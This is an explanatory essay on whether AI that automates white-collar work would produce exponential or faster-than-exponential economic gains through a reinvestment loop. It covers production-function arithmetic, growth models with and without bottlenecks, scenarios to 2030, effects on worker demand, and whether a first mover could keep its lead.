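# Whether AI that does white-collar work would bring exponential gains, and how far that depends on who builds it first

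## The argument, step by step

White-collar work is paid work that people do mainly with information, such as bookkeeping, programming, drafting contracts or planning a sales campaign. Most of it takes little more than a computer. An artificial intelligence (AI) system able to do a good part of it would be valuable to whoever sold or used it. According to one argument, the gains would also compound, because AI earns money or raises output by doing white-collar work, the proceeds pay for better AI, and the better AI does more of the work. This cycle is the reinvestment loop. In some versions of the argument, most of the gains go to the first mover, the company or country that first has a system able to do a given share of white-collar work.

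In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed a related idea, that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The reinvestment loop works through money, so unlike Good's loop it can run even if AI contributes nothing to its own design. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a survey of such loops from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, rates the evidence for a loop through revenue and chips as stronger than the evidence for Good's.

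### The premises

1. An AI system does some white-collar work at acceptable quality and at lower cost than people. The fraction it does, weighted by wages, is the automated share.
2. This work brings revenue to the system's owner, or more output to the firms that use it.
3. The owner and its investors put part of the proceeds into chips and research.
4. That spending makes AI more capable.
5. More capable AI raises the automated share.
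6. The cycle repeats, and each round adds at least as large a percentage as the round before.
7. The first mover stays ahead long enough to collect most of the gains.

Premises 1 to 6 are about growth and premise 7 is about who receives the gains, so a reader can accept the growth and still doubt that whoever builds the AI first would keep them.

The case for reinvestment starts with the possibility that a chip could earn far more than it costs to run. 80,000 Hours suggests that if a chip costing about $2 an hour to run could do a knowledge worker's job, it could earn $20 an hour, or even $200. At such margins, the owner would buy more chips. Roughly half of AI chips now run existing models and half train new ones, so doubling the number of chips would double the computing power for both. The owner could then sell the work of twice as many copies of its AI, and each copy should be better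 because it was trained with more computing power, so revenue might more than double.

An argument about jobs starts in much the same way. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) breaks the case for mass white-collar unemployment into three premises: AI will soon be able to do most tasks in most white-collar professions, employers will adopt it quickly, and new jobs will not make up for the lost ones. The reinvestment loop does not depend on the last of these and could run at full employment. It does depend on adoption, an easily overlooked step between premises 1 and 2 of the reinvestment argument. A system that can do the work earns nothing until firms use it, and the people Tawil calls "the patient" expect errors and the work of reorganising firms to hold adoption back for decades.

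### Exponential, and faster than exponential

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. At 20 percent a year, a quantity doubles about every 3.8 years. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four years, the next two, the next one and so on, any number of doublings fits inside eight years, so something needed for growth always runs short before then. According to 80,000 Hours' figures, world output has grown in both ways. Its growth rate rose from almost nothing before farming to perhaps 0.1 percent a year after it, and to more than 1 percent with the Industrial Revolution, and has been steady for the past hundred years.

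How much each round returns determines which pattern, if either, the loop would follow. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman estimates that each doubling of computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. That is roughly 15 percent more money to pay for the next doubling, so growth depended heavily on chips getting cheaper. Shulman expects that as computers take on a larger share of tasks, doubling computing power will at least double revenue. 80,000 Hours puts the yearly growth of the leading AI companies' computing power at three to four times and of their revenue at four to five times. These figures are consistent with such a return but don't establish it, because they cover a handful of companies with a new product, while Shulman's estimate covers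 a whole industry over decades. The growth in computing power also may not have caused the growth in revenue.

The automated share of white-collar work also cannot exceed 100 percent, a limit that discussions of exponential gains tend to overlook. If the share starts at 10 percent and doubles every year, it reaches that limit in a little over three years. Further gains would have to come from physical work or from work that nobody pays for today, such as legal advice for people who cannot afford a lawyer or research that costs too much to attempt. 80,000 Hours expects drastic change but concedes that, without robots, the process winds down once an additional AI chip earns less than it costs to make.

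### Three things that might grow

People who say AI will grow exponentially may mean the revenue of AI companies, the output of the economy or the capability of the systems, and one of these can grow exponentially while the others don't.

AI revenue can rise steeply for years, particularly from a small base, without adding much to national output. If a firm replaces a clerk paid $60,000 a year with an AI service that does the same job for $20,000, AI revenue rises by $20,000 but the firm produces the same amount as before. The economy's output rises only when the clerk goes on to produce something else. Conversely, if competition between developers pushes the price of the service close to its running cost, users may produce a good deal more while the developers earn little.

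Capability is harder, because it has no natural unit. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and the first four score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a test index. Their scores rise linearly. Suppose also that the longest tasks these models can complete would take a skilled person one, two, four and eight hours. Measured by task length, the same models improve exponentially. Both measures can be right because every ten points on the index correspond to a doubling of task length, so the index behaves like a logarithm. A test scored in percent would add a further distortion, since scores must level off near 100 however fast the systems improve.

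The claim that "capability grows exponentially" means little without a scale. For the reinvestment loop, the relevant scale is the wage value of the work a system can take over, and task length is an uncertain guide to that. Going from four-hour to eight-hour tasks might let a system do much more of an engineer's job but hardly any more of a receptionist's. The effect on the automated share depends on how much employers pay for each kind of work.

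### What white-collar work is worth

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), 155.5 million US employees earned an average of $69,770 a year in May 2025, or about $10.85 trillion in total. The bureau has no white-collar category, but eight of its occupational groups consist mainly of office work. Multiplying employment by mean pay in each group gives its wage bill.

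| Occupational group | Employees (millions) | Mean annual wage | Wage bill ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 11.1 | $145,260 | 1,617 |
| Business and financial operations | 10.5 | $95,230 | 1,003 |
| Office and administrative support | 17.8 | $51,560 | 915 |
| Computer and mathematical | 5.3 | $120,080 | 632 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2.6 | $106,830 | 280 |
| Legal | 1.3 | $139,510 | 182 |
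| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 2.0 | $79,790 | 163 |
| Life, physical and social science | 1.5 | $94,600 | 139 |

Workers in the eight groups make up a third of employees and earn about $4.93 trillion, or 45 percent of all wages. The grouping is rough, since it includes mail carriers and restaurant managers but not teachers, insurance agents or the desk work doctors do. Adding education alone would bring the total to more than $5.5 trillion. The bureau also leaves out the self-employed, overtime and the cost of benefits, so employers spend more on this work than the table shows.

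A different method gives nearly the same result. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) classified every US occupation by whether it could be done entirely from home. It found that 37 percent of jobs could be, and that these jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. That share of the 2025 wage total is about $5.0 trillion. This may be too high, since Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* reports that Dingel and Neiman regard 37 percent as an upper bound.

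Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to label which job tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, can be done remotely. The model labeled about 34 percent of tasks as remote, but all five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13 percent of occupations. If those figures are right, an AI system confined to a computer would more often take over parts of jobs than whole ones, which is a good reason to measure the automated share by the wages attached to tasks rather than by the number of jobs that disappear.

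A reliable worldwide figure is harder to find. Dingel and Neiman extended their classification to 85 other countries and found that poorer economies have a smaller share of jobs that people can do at home. Converting these shares into dollars would require comparable wages by occupation for each country. Scaling up the American total by population would overstate the worldwide figure.

In a hypothetical country, with round numbers close to the American ones, employers pay $5 trillion a year for white-collar work, and one developer has an AI system that can do 10 percent of it. At human wages, that work is worth $500 billion a year, a little more than half of what American employers pay all their office and administrative staff. The developer could not charge more than that, because customers would switch only if the AI cost less than the people. Its actual revenue would therefore be lower,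 and its profit lower still after the cost of running the system.

### Where the objections strike

The objection that AI may be a poor substitute for the rest of the economy challenges premise 2, at the step from work done to output. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Growth models include it in the formula for combining inputs. When it is above 1, a firm can use a lot of the cheap input and little of the expensive one, but when it is below 1, the scarce input limits output. For example, if an architect's office uses AI to design ten times as many houses but the number of builders stays the same, few extra houses get built. The builders are then a bottleneck, which is a task or input that AI does not supply and that limits what the rest can produce.

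Epoch AI illustrates the two cases with examples from history. Farming became vastly more productive, but people did not want unlimited food, so agriculture shrank to 1 or 2 percent of the American economy. In contrast, when British mills mechanised spinning and weaving, textiles grew into a larger part of the economy. Shulman gives an example closer to AI. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did arithmetic. Machines now do billions of times as much of it, but nobody earns billions of times those people's wages from it, because the other inputs that arithmetic is combined with did not grow as fast. Dingel and Neiman, writing for CEPR, a network of economists, gave a similar warning about their own estimate. They said a share of wages does not translate directly into a share of output, because the work people can do at home probably depends on the work they cannot, and vice versa.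 This objection grows stronger with each round of the loop, because the remaining work matters more as AI does more of the white-collar work.

Other doubts concern the cost of continued gains. Three costs should be distinguished because different people pay them. The next-step cost is what a developer must spend to produce the next improvement in AI capability. The adaptation cost is what must be spent to fit an existing system to a particular job, firm or industry, through work such as connecting it to a company's ledgers, checking its errors and changing who signs off on what. Customers usually pay much of this cost. The imitation cost is what a follower must spend to match a capability someone else already has.

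One objection to premise 4 is that follow-on development may cost more than the gains pay for. In the invented example, each further percentage point of automated share is worth $50 billion of work a year, and the loop stalls once a system that adds a point costs more to develop than its developer can earn from it before a newer one replaces it. AI progress could continue on investors' or government money, but it would no longer pay for itself. High adaptation costs are an objection to premise 5, because a more capable system raises the automated share only as fast as firms can fit it to their work. If each industry needs its own expensive fitting, the second $500 billion of work may be slower to win than the first, even with a much better model.

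The remaining objection is to premise 7, and holds that the lead may be too short to matter. A lead is the time between the first mover reaching a given capability and the next developer reaching it, and it tends to be short where imitation is cheap. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how large a lead could become, and whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world. 80,000 Hours grants that competition could drive down AI companies' revenues, but argues that rapid progress has so far let a few leaders sell something clearly better than the cheap models behind them. Adaptation costs may also help the leader, since a firm that has paid to build one system into its work would have to pay again to switch. If followers do catch up quickly, that also weakens premise 3, because the first mover has to cut its price and has less to reinvest.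 The firms that buy AI, however, pay less and can afford to automate more.

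## Growth models: what automating part of office work does to output

How much output rises when AI takes over some white-collar work depends on what the rest of the economy can do with the extra work. Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula that gives output for any mix of inputs. A common choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. For two groups of tasks it is:

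Y = (a·R^ρ + (1 − a)·N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, R is the amount of work in the tasks AI takes over, N is the amount of work in all other tasks, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between them. The number a is the share of total spending that goes to the first group of tasks before AI arrives. R and N both start at 1, so Y does as well.

### A worked example

If AI makes 30 percent of the economy's tasks ten times as productive and all other inputs stay fixed, then a is 0.3, R rises to 10 and N stays at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ equals −1 and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (0.3/10 + 0.7), so output rises to 1.37 times its original level. At an elasticity of 2, output rises to 2.7 times its original level. At an elasticity of 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but as ρ nears zero it approaches R^0.3 × N^0.7, which puts output at 2.0 times its original level.

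The arithmetic of the 0.5 case is the same as for a 100-minute commute that includes 30 minutes by train. A train ten times as fast cuts the commute to 73 minutes, so the traveller could make 1.37 times as many trips in the same time. Even if the train took no time, the other 70 minutes would limit the traveller to 1.43 times as many trips. Output likewise cannot exceed 1.43 times its original level, however productive AI becomes at its tasks. A second tenfold improvement in AI's productivity adds less than 4 percent to output, so AI's capability in these tasks could grow exponentially for years while output levelled off. At an elasticity of 1 or above, output has no ceiling, because firms can keep using more of AI's work in place of everything else.

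The example so far assumes that every worker stays in place, but AI may free the people who used to do the automated tasks for other work. If 30 of every 100 workers did those tasks and all of them move to the rest of the economy, the remaining tasks have 100 workers instead of 70. N then rises to 1.43, and at an elasticity of 0.5 output rises 1.92-fold.

| Elasticity | AI tasks 10 times as productive, nobody moves | Same, half of displaced workers move | Same, all displaced workers move | AI tasks infinitely productive, nobody moves |
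|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.65 | 1.92 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 2.56 | no limit |
| 2 | 2.72 | 2.96 | 3.19 | no limit |

In the 0.5 case, moving the workers to other jobs raises output far more than making the AI infinitely good. Most of the benefit of an AI bookkeeper would therefore come from the work former bookkeepers do next. The table overstates this benefit because it counts displaced office workers as fully productive in their new jobs from the first day.

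The ceiling also rises with the share of tasks that AI takes over, and it rises faster as that share grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, if no displaced workers move to other work, output can at most double when AI takes over half of all tasks. Going from 30 to 40 percent of tasks raises the ceiling from 1.43 to 1.67 times current output, while going from 80 to 90 percent raises it from 5 to 10 times. An AI system confined to a computer couldn't take over that large a share. If it took over all American white-collar work, which accounts for about 45 percent of wages, the ceiling would be roughly 1.8 times current output, or 3.3 times if every displaced worker moved to other work. That would still be an enormous gain, but it would happen once rather than keep compounding.

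An elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but that ceiling can be high. With 30 percent of tasks automated and no workers moving to other tasks, output can rise by at most 9 percent at an elasticity of 0.2, but to about 25 times its starting level at 0.9. The elasticity hardly matters while AI's effect is small. If AI made the same tasks 10 percent more productive, output would rise by 2.8 to 3.0 percent at all three elasticities in the table. Forecasters who disagree about bottlenecks can therefore make very similar forecasts for the next few years.

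### How easily office work replaces other work

Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI put remote tasks at 34 percent of the total. He then needed the elasticity of substitution between remote work and other work, but no good long-run data exist for it, so he looked first at the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. Barnett reasons that output would have fallen much further if remote work were a poor replacement for work done in person. He also fitted the production function to American data since 2008 and got an elasticity of 12.9, which he warns readers to take "with a huge grain of salt".

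The pandemic is weak evidence about the elasticity in the formula. Accountants who began working from home in April 2020 still did accounts, and builders still needed the same bricks. This shows that many tasks can change location with little difficulty, but the elasticity concerns whether a hundred times as many accounts could make up for missing bricks. The work that moved home was also the work best suited to moving, and government payments supported spending in the meantime. Barnett considers another explanation, that people can do far more than 34 percent of tasks remotely. He replies that this would also make the effect of automation large, but that is true only if AI can do those additional tasks.

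Barnett's second method uses the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour in place of one between tasks. A meta-analysis of 682 estimates found that most lay between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be nearer 4 because low estimates were more likely to be published. These figures probably overstate how well tasks replace each other, because a skilled worker can usually do some of an unskilled worker's tasks, but a language model that drafts contracts cannot lay bricks. As a pessimistic bound, Barnett uses 0.5, the value some studies assume between food and other goods.

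Economists who model tasks tend to start near Barnett's pessimistic bound. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They base that value on an estimate for three broad occupation groups and acknowledge that other estimates are above 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume an even lower value and cite a 2025 estimate by Young of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour. In their model, low substitution applies only between tasks. The economy is more flexible than the low value suggests, because a machine can fully replace a person within a task and firms can hand over more tasks as machines improve.

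None of these numbers comes from an economy in which one kind of work became a hundred times as plentiful. For AI without robots, an elasticity below 1 looks better supported than Barnett's preferred 10, at least over the first decade. Over longer periods, firms can redesign products and buildings to use less of whatever is scarce, which would raise the elasticity.

Barnett assumes that AI multiplies the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the displaced workers move to other tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, output then roughly doubles, though the formula gives only a 1.5-fold rise if nobody moves. At an elasticity of 10, output grows more than tenfold, which he considers the more likely case. Over ten years, a doubling is about 7 percent growth a year and a tenfold rise about 26 percent. With his inputs and an elasticity of 10, the formula gives about a 31-fold rise in output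 if remote work increases 100-fold, and about a 300-fold rise if it increases 1,000-fold. These results are so large because the formula holds the elasticity constant far outside any range in which anyone has measured it.

### Models in which growth takes off

Barnett's calculation gives a large but finite rise. Growth can stay fast only if AI replaces labour much more broadly. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three arguments that AI could cause explosive growth, defined as world output exceeding its previous peak by more than 30 percent within a year.

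Erdil and Besiroglu's first argument is that money can buy more machines and more research but not more people, so if AI can do people's work, money can buy every input. They write output as Y = A·K^β, where K is the stock of machines, including those that now do human work, and A is the level of technology. Research spending, I, raises A, but new ideas get harder to find, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−φ)·I^λ. Output then grows faster than exponentially whenever λ/φ + β is greater than 1. If doubling the machines doubles output, β is 1 and any positive return to research is enough. Using published estimates of how quickly ideas become harder to find, they calculate that the condition holds for β as low as 0.68.

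Their second argument requires only more copies of the AI, not new technology. In this model, growth is exponential and settles at a constant rate above 30 percent a year if an AI system that does one worker's job costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the fraction of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of AI chips in 2023 and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, a savings rate of 20 percent is enough, and Western countries have saved that much in the past. However, the estimate covers chips and electricity, assumes software about as efficient as a brain, and leaves out the robot needed to do a bricklayer's or a nurse's job.

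The third argument applies even where bottlenecks cap output, because a limited gain still produces very fast growth if it arrives quickly. In the worked example, output rises 1.92-fold, which is about 7 percent growth a year over ten years but nearly 39 percent a year over two. This is their main reply to economists who cite bottlenecks, and it is fair, since a cap on output doesn't limit how fast the economy reaches it. It is also the only one of the three arguments that could work for AI restricted to white-collar work, though the fast growth would be temporary.

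Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and a preference for human-made goods, and find that many lack an estimate of how much growth they would prevent. They still put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, partly because the prediction requires using growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

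In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek find that capital can drive growth on its own once it becomes a good enough substitute for labour. In the extreme case, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and the growth rate depends on how many new machines one machine can build in a year. Growth is exponential if that number stays fixed and faster than exponential if it rises. They note that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is at most 1 today.

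Trammell and Korinek find that natural resources need not prevent fast growth. Land and other fixed resources earn less than 5 percent of income. In a model where machines do all the work and land receives a constant 5 percent of income, growth is exponential instead of faster than exponential. Its long-run rate is the rate of technical progress divided by 0.05, so 1 percent progress a year supports 20 percent growth. They also consider a case where machines replace labour in making other machines but not in making consumer goods. If machines and labour are poor substitutes in making consumer goods, the stock of machines can grow rapidly while consumption remains limited by human labour. A reinvestment loop confined to chips and data centres could have a similar result.

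Assumptions about timing can also dominate the result. Epoch AI has also built GATE, a detailed model of AI investment and automation. Its default scenario has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, a forecast that can be checked against next year's statistics. On Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast on economic research, the hosts reacted to that number with disbelief.

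### Models in which bottlenecks hold growth back

The opposing models share much of this mathematics. A 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea of cost disease to AI. When one part of the economy gets cheaper and people do not want proportionally more of it, spending shifts to the parts that improve slowly, which then determine overall growth. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold improvement shrinks the AI tasks' share of spending from 30 percent to 4, after which changes in those tasks barely affect total output. According to Jones and Tonetti, the 2019 paper also found that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Aghion and his coauthors disagree with the optimists about how close AI will come to doing everything.

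Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links" and try to measure them. They estimate that since 1950 machines in American business have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each does. They also estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) would have been 87 percent lower through 2023. By this account, most of the benefit from machines came from moving more tasks to them, and much less came from improving them at tasks they already did.

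They next let automation produce ideas that lead to more automation and run the model forward with two sets of numbers. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite in the equations, around 2060. In both cases growth speeds up slowly at first, because the explosion occurs only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026) gives an example of such a link in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

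These results are unusually sensitive for findings quoted so often. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti found that faster growth would raise output by 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060, and warned that the numbers would change. One path in that draft also ended in infinite income, but it looked much like the others for 75 years. In the March draft, they dropped the headline figures and added the scenario based on the computer industry, which brings the explosion forward to around 2060. In both drafts, they relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

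Critics object mainly to the assumed pace. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links, and quotes the 4 percent figure from the January draft as an example of the economists' view. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13 percent a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. This objection is compatible with the weak-link mechanism, because faster automation, particularly of physical work, would remove the weak links earlier.

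Daron Acemoglu's estimate is much lower for a different reason. Jones and Tonetti report that he expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. In a task model, the output gain from a modest improvement is roughly the affected tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the percentage cost saving on those tasks. With invented numbers, if AI cuts costs by 15 percent in tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy, output rises by about 0.75 percent, or less than 0.1 percent a year for ten years. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) attributes such differences to three assumptions: how many tasks AI affects, how quickly firms adopt it and how much they invest alongside it. The elasticity is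 not among them, which is consistent with the earlier worked example, where it mattered little for small improvements. If AI can do a far larger share of tasks than Acemoglu assumed, his estimate is too low whether or not bottlenecks exist.

*We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do all economically valuable work, including physical work through machines, if it has enough computing power. Restrepo separates essential work, such as producing energy, which growth cannot do without, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, whose supply can stay fixed while the economy grows. AI eventually does every type of essential work, although people may still do some of it. From then on, each additional unit of computing power adds the same amount of output, so the economy grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does scientific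 research, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing power, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β equal to 2, output would grow one and a half times as fast.

Restrepo finds no runaway growth, but he assumes that computing power grows at a constant rate and does not model who pays for it. If higher output were reinvested to make computing power grow faster, his formula would give an accelerating economy, as in the models that Erdil and Besiroglu review. Even without that reinvestment, the growth rate of computing power may not be a low limit on economic growth. The leading AI companies' computing power has been growing three- to fourfold a year, a pace that no whole economy could match for long. Restrepo's result describes where the economy ends up once AI can do everything, so it is of little use for predicting the decades when AI can do office work but not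 much else.

### Scenarios to 2030

Korinek and colleagues model the transition as AI takes over cognitive work, leaving out robots. AI affects only cognitive occupations, which they define as management, professional, sales and office jobs, and displaced workers have to search for work elsewhere. Their three scenarios differ mainly in how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it and how much it improves each task. By 2030, output is 1.6 percent higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial one and 32 percent higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, economic growth reaches 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

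They compare the modest case with Acemoglu's estimate, the substantial case with forecasts that banks and consultants published in 2023, and the extreme case with work on AGI such as the 2024 scenarios of Korinek and Donghyun Suh. The elasticity is 0.5 in every scenario, so changes in what AI can do and how far firms use it can move the same economy from 1.6 percent to 32 percent. Faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity in every scenario, which they call a lower bound because they omit some of the feedback between research and automation.

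Charles Jones is an author of this paper, of the 2019 paper on cost disease and of both works on weak links, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among separate teams would be. His extreme scenario also goes far beyond what most economists expect. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a blog's summary of a survey of economists and AI experts, respondents predicted American growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, up from 2.4 percent in 2025, even if AI makes extremely rapid progress by 2030. Bottlenecks could justify such a forecast, but in the worked example growth is faster than that even with the low elasticity, provided AI takes over 30 percent of tasks within a decade and the displaced workers find other jobs. The respondents must therefore expect slow adoption, tighter bottlenecks or long spells out of work.

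### If displaced workers stop spending

All these models assume that someone buys the extra output. A popular objection is that workers who lose their wages stop buying, so AI destroys the demand its owners rely on. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this problem with competing firms and ask why firms that can see the danger would not hold back from replacing workers.

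Replacing the clerk from the first section, who is paid $60,000 a year, with a $20,000 AI service saves the employer $40,000 a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use illustrative values in which workers spend half their income on the goods of the sector they work in and recover 30 percent of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits. With those values, replacing the clerk cuts the sector's sales by $21,000 a year. If the sector has ten equal firms, the employer loses only $2,100 of that and its rivals lose the rest. Fitting AI to each further task costs more. A firm acting alone stops when that cost reaches $37,900, which is its saving minus its own lost sales. The ten firms together would do best to stop at $19,000, the saving minus the whole sector's lost sales, which would mean about half as much automation.

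Every firm automates too much by this measure, even if it foresees the result, because holding back would not protect it from the effects of its rivals' layoffs. More competition makes the problem worse, whereas a monopolist would hold back because it would bear the whole loss. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem. A universal basic income raises demand by the same amount whatever firms do, so it doesn't change their incentive to automate.

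The basic version of the model assumes that wages are fixed, that AI lowers costs without raising any firm's output, and that the firms' owners spend nothing in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax these assumptions one at a time and report that firms still automate too much. This distortion disappears if displaced workers recover all of their lost income, and it reverses if they move to better-paid jobs, in which case firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention data-centre construction as a possible source of such jobs but think income losses are more likely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting falls in earnings.

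Economists usually reply by looking at the economy as a whole. In an article on the financial site Finviz, an economist named MacDonell argues that income from higher production always goes to someone, who will probably spend or invest it, and that the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates if demand weakens. This is a better reply to the claim of a general collapse than to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, in whose model firms lose sales when spending leaves their own sector. But money that leaves one sector usually goes to another, so their result does not establish that total demand would fall. MacDonell's reply is also incomplete, because rate cuts have less effect when rates are near zero, and wealthy owners may save much of a sudden gain.

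In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output in 2030 is 32 percent higher than without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to 45. Workers as a group therefore earn about 1 percent less than they would have without AI, and the whole gain goes to owners of capital. Many office workers would lose badly, while wages in other occupations would rise. Whether anyone bought the extra output would depend on what the owners did with their income. The scenario can't be used to settle this, because Korinek and colleagues leave out the feedback from layoffs to demand.

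Some of that income can go into the reinvestment loop, where money spent on chips and data centres becomes income for the people and companies that supply them. This can support demand for as long as investors expect the data centres to pay off, which eventually requires customers. If those customers don't appear, AI companies lose the revenue that pays for the next round of investment. The automated share might still rise for a while, because each firm in the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas saves money by replacing one more clerk.

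## Models of reinvestment: whether each gain pays for the next

Most growth models take improvements in AI as given. In the reinvestment loop, someone has to pay for them, and whether the gains are enough to do so depends on how fast the cost of each further improvement rises compared with revenue.

### A simple model

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from AI that does white-collar work and spends half of that on development. The next improvement costs $10 billion, so the developer needs two years to pay for it. Every later improvement costs three times as much as the one before. How long the developer needs to pay for each of those depends on how much each improvement changes its revenue.

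| Each step makes revenue | First wait (years) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Triple | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Quadruple | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

If each step multiplies the cost by k and revenue by m, each wait is k/m times as long as the last. When m equals k, revenue grows exponentially. When m is larger than k, growth is faster than exponential, and in the quadrupling case the waits never total more than eight years. When m is smaller than k, revenue keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. A developer whose revenue doubles with each step takes 16 years to reach $160 billion a year, while one whose revenue triples passes that figure in six.

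If k exceeds m, reinvesting a larger share of revenue doesn't stop the waits between gains from growing. If the developer with doubling revenue reinvested all of it, every wait would be half as long, but each would still be 50 percent longer than the one before. Cheaper chips slow this growth because they lower k, while competition speeds it up because price cuts lower m.

White-collar work alone also can't keep the ratio favourable indefinitely. If revenue started at $10 billion and tripled each time, it would exceed the American white-collar wage bill of about $5 trillion at the sixth step.

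### Paying before the revenue exists

Outside investors can pay for a step that revenue doesn't yet cover. If revenue only doubles with each step, the developer can still take a step every two years as long as investors make up the difference.

| Step | Cost ($ billion) | Developer's own money over two years | Investors' money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 90 | 40 | 50 |
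| 4 | 270 | 80 | 190 |
| 5 | 810 | 160 | 650 |

By the end of the fifth step, investors have put in $900 billion. Paying them 10 percent a year would take $90 billion, more than half of what the developer then has available to reinvest. Investors might accept this if they expected a later step to raise revenue far more than the earlier ones, for instance because AI could then do whole jobs. They can fund the loop through a few weak steps, but they won't fund it indefinitely if every step is weak.

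According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, investors' expectations, rather than current revenue, finance most of AI developers' budgets. They suggest measuring how much extra budget a gain in capability brings in, whether from sales or from fundraising. That is a sensible way to predict next year's spending, but it can't show whether the loop pays for itself or investors are subsidising it.

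### The research-production equation

The next-step cost tends to rise because good ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives an example from AI: developers improved their models by deleting duplicated text from the training data, which they can do only once. Charles Jones put the general idea into an equation in 1995, and most models of AI progress use some version of it:

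Yearly gain in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, which in AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. This efficiency doubles when a developer can train an equally good model with half the computing power. R is research effort and δ (delta) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as many discoveries. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

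Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ × R^λ × A^(−β), which falls as technology advances unless research effort rises. If λ and β are both 1, research effort stays the same, and technology first doubles in one year, the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four. To keep the growth rate constant in this case, the developer has to double its research effort each time technology doubles. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, is roughly the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research doubles.

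Two feedback loops can raise research effort. In the technological loop, which is Good's idea, AI does AI research, so better AI adds to R directly. In the economic loop, AI's work raises revenue or output, and the proceeds pay for researchers and chips.

The reinvestment loop is economic, but automating more white-collar work might also start the technological loop, because AI research is itself white-collar work. That research is a tiny part of the white-collar wage bill, and AI could automate a great deal of other office work without automating research, or could automate research first.

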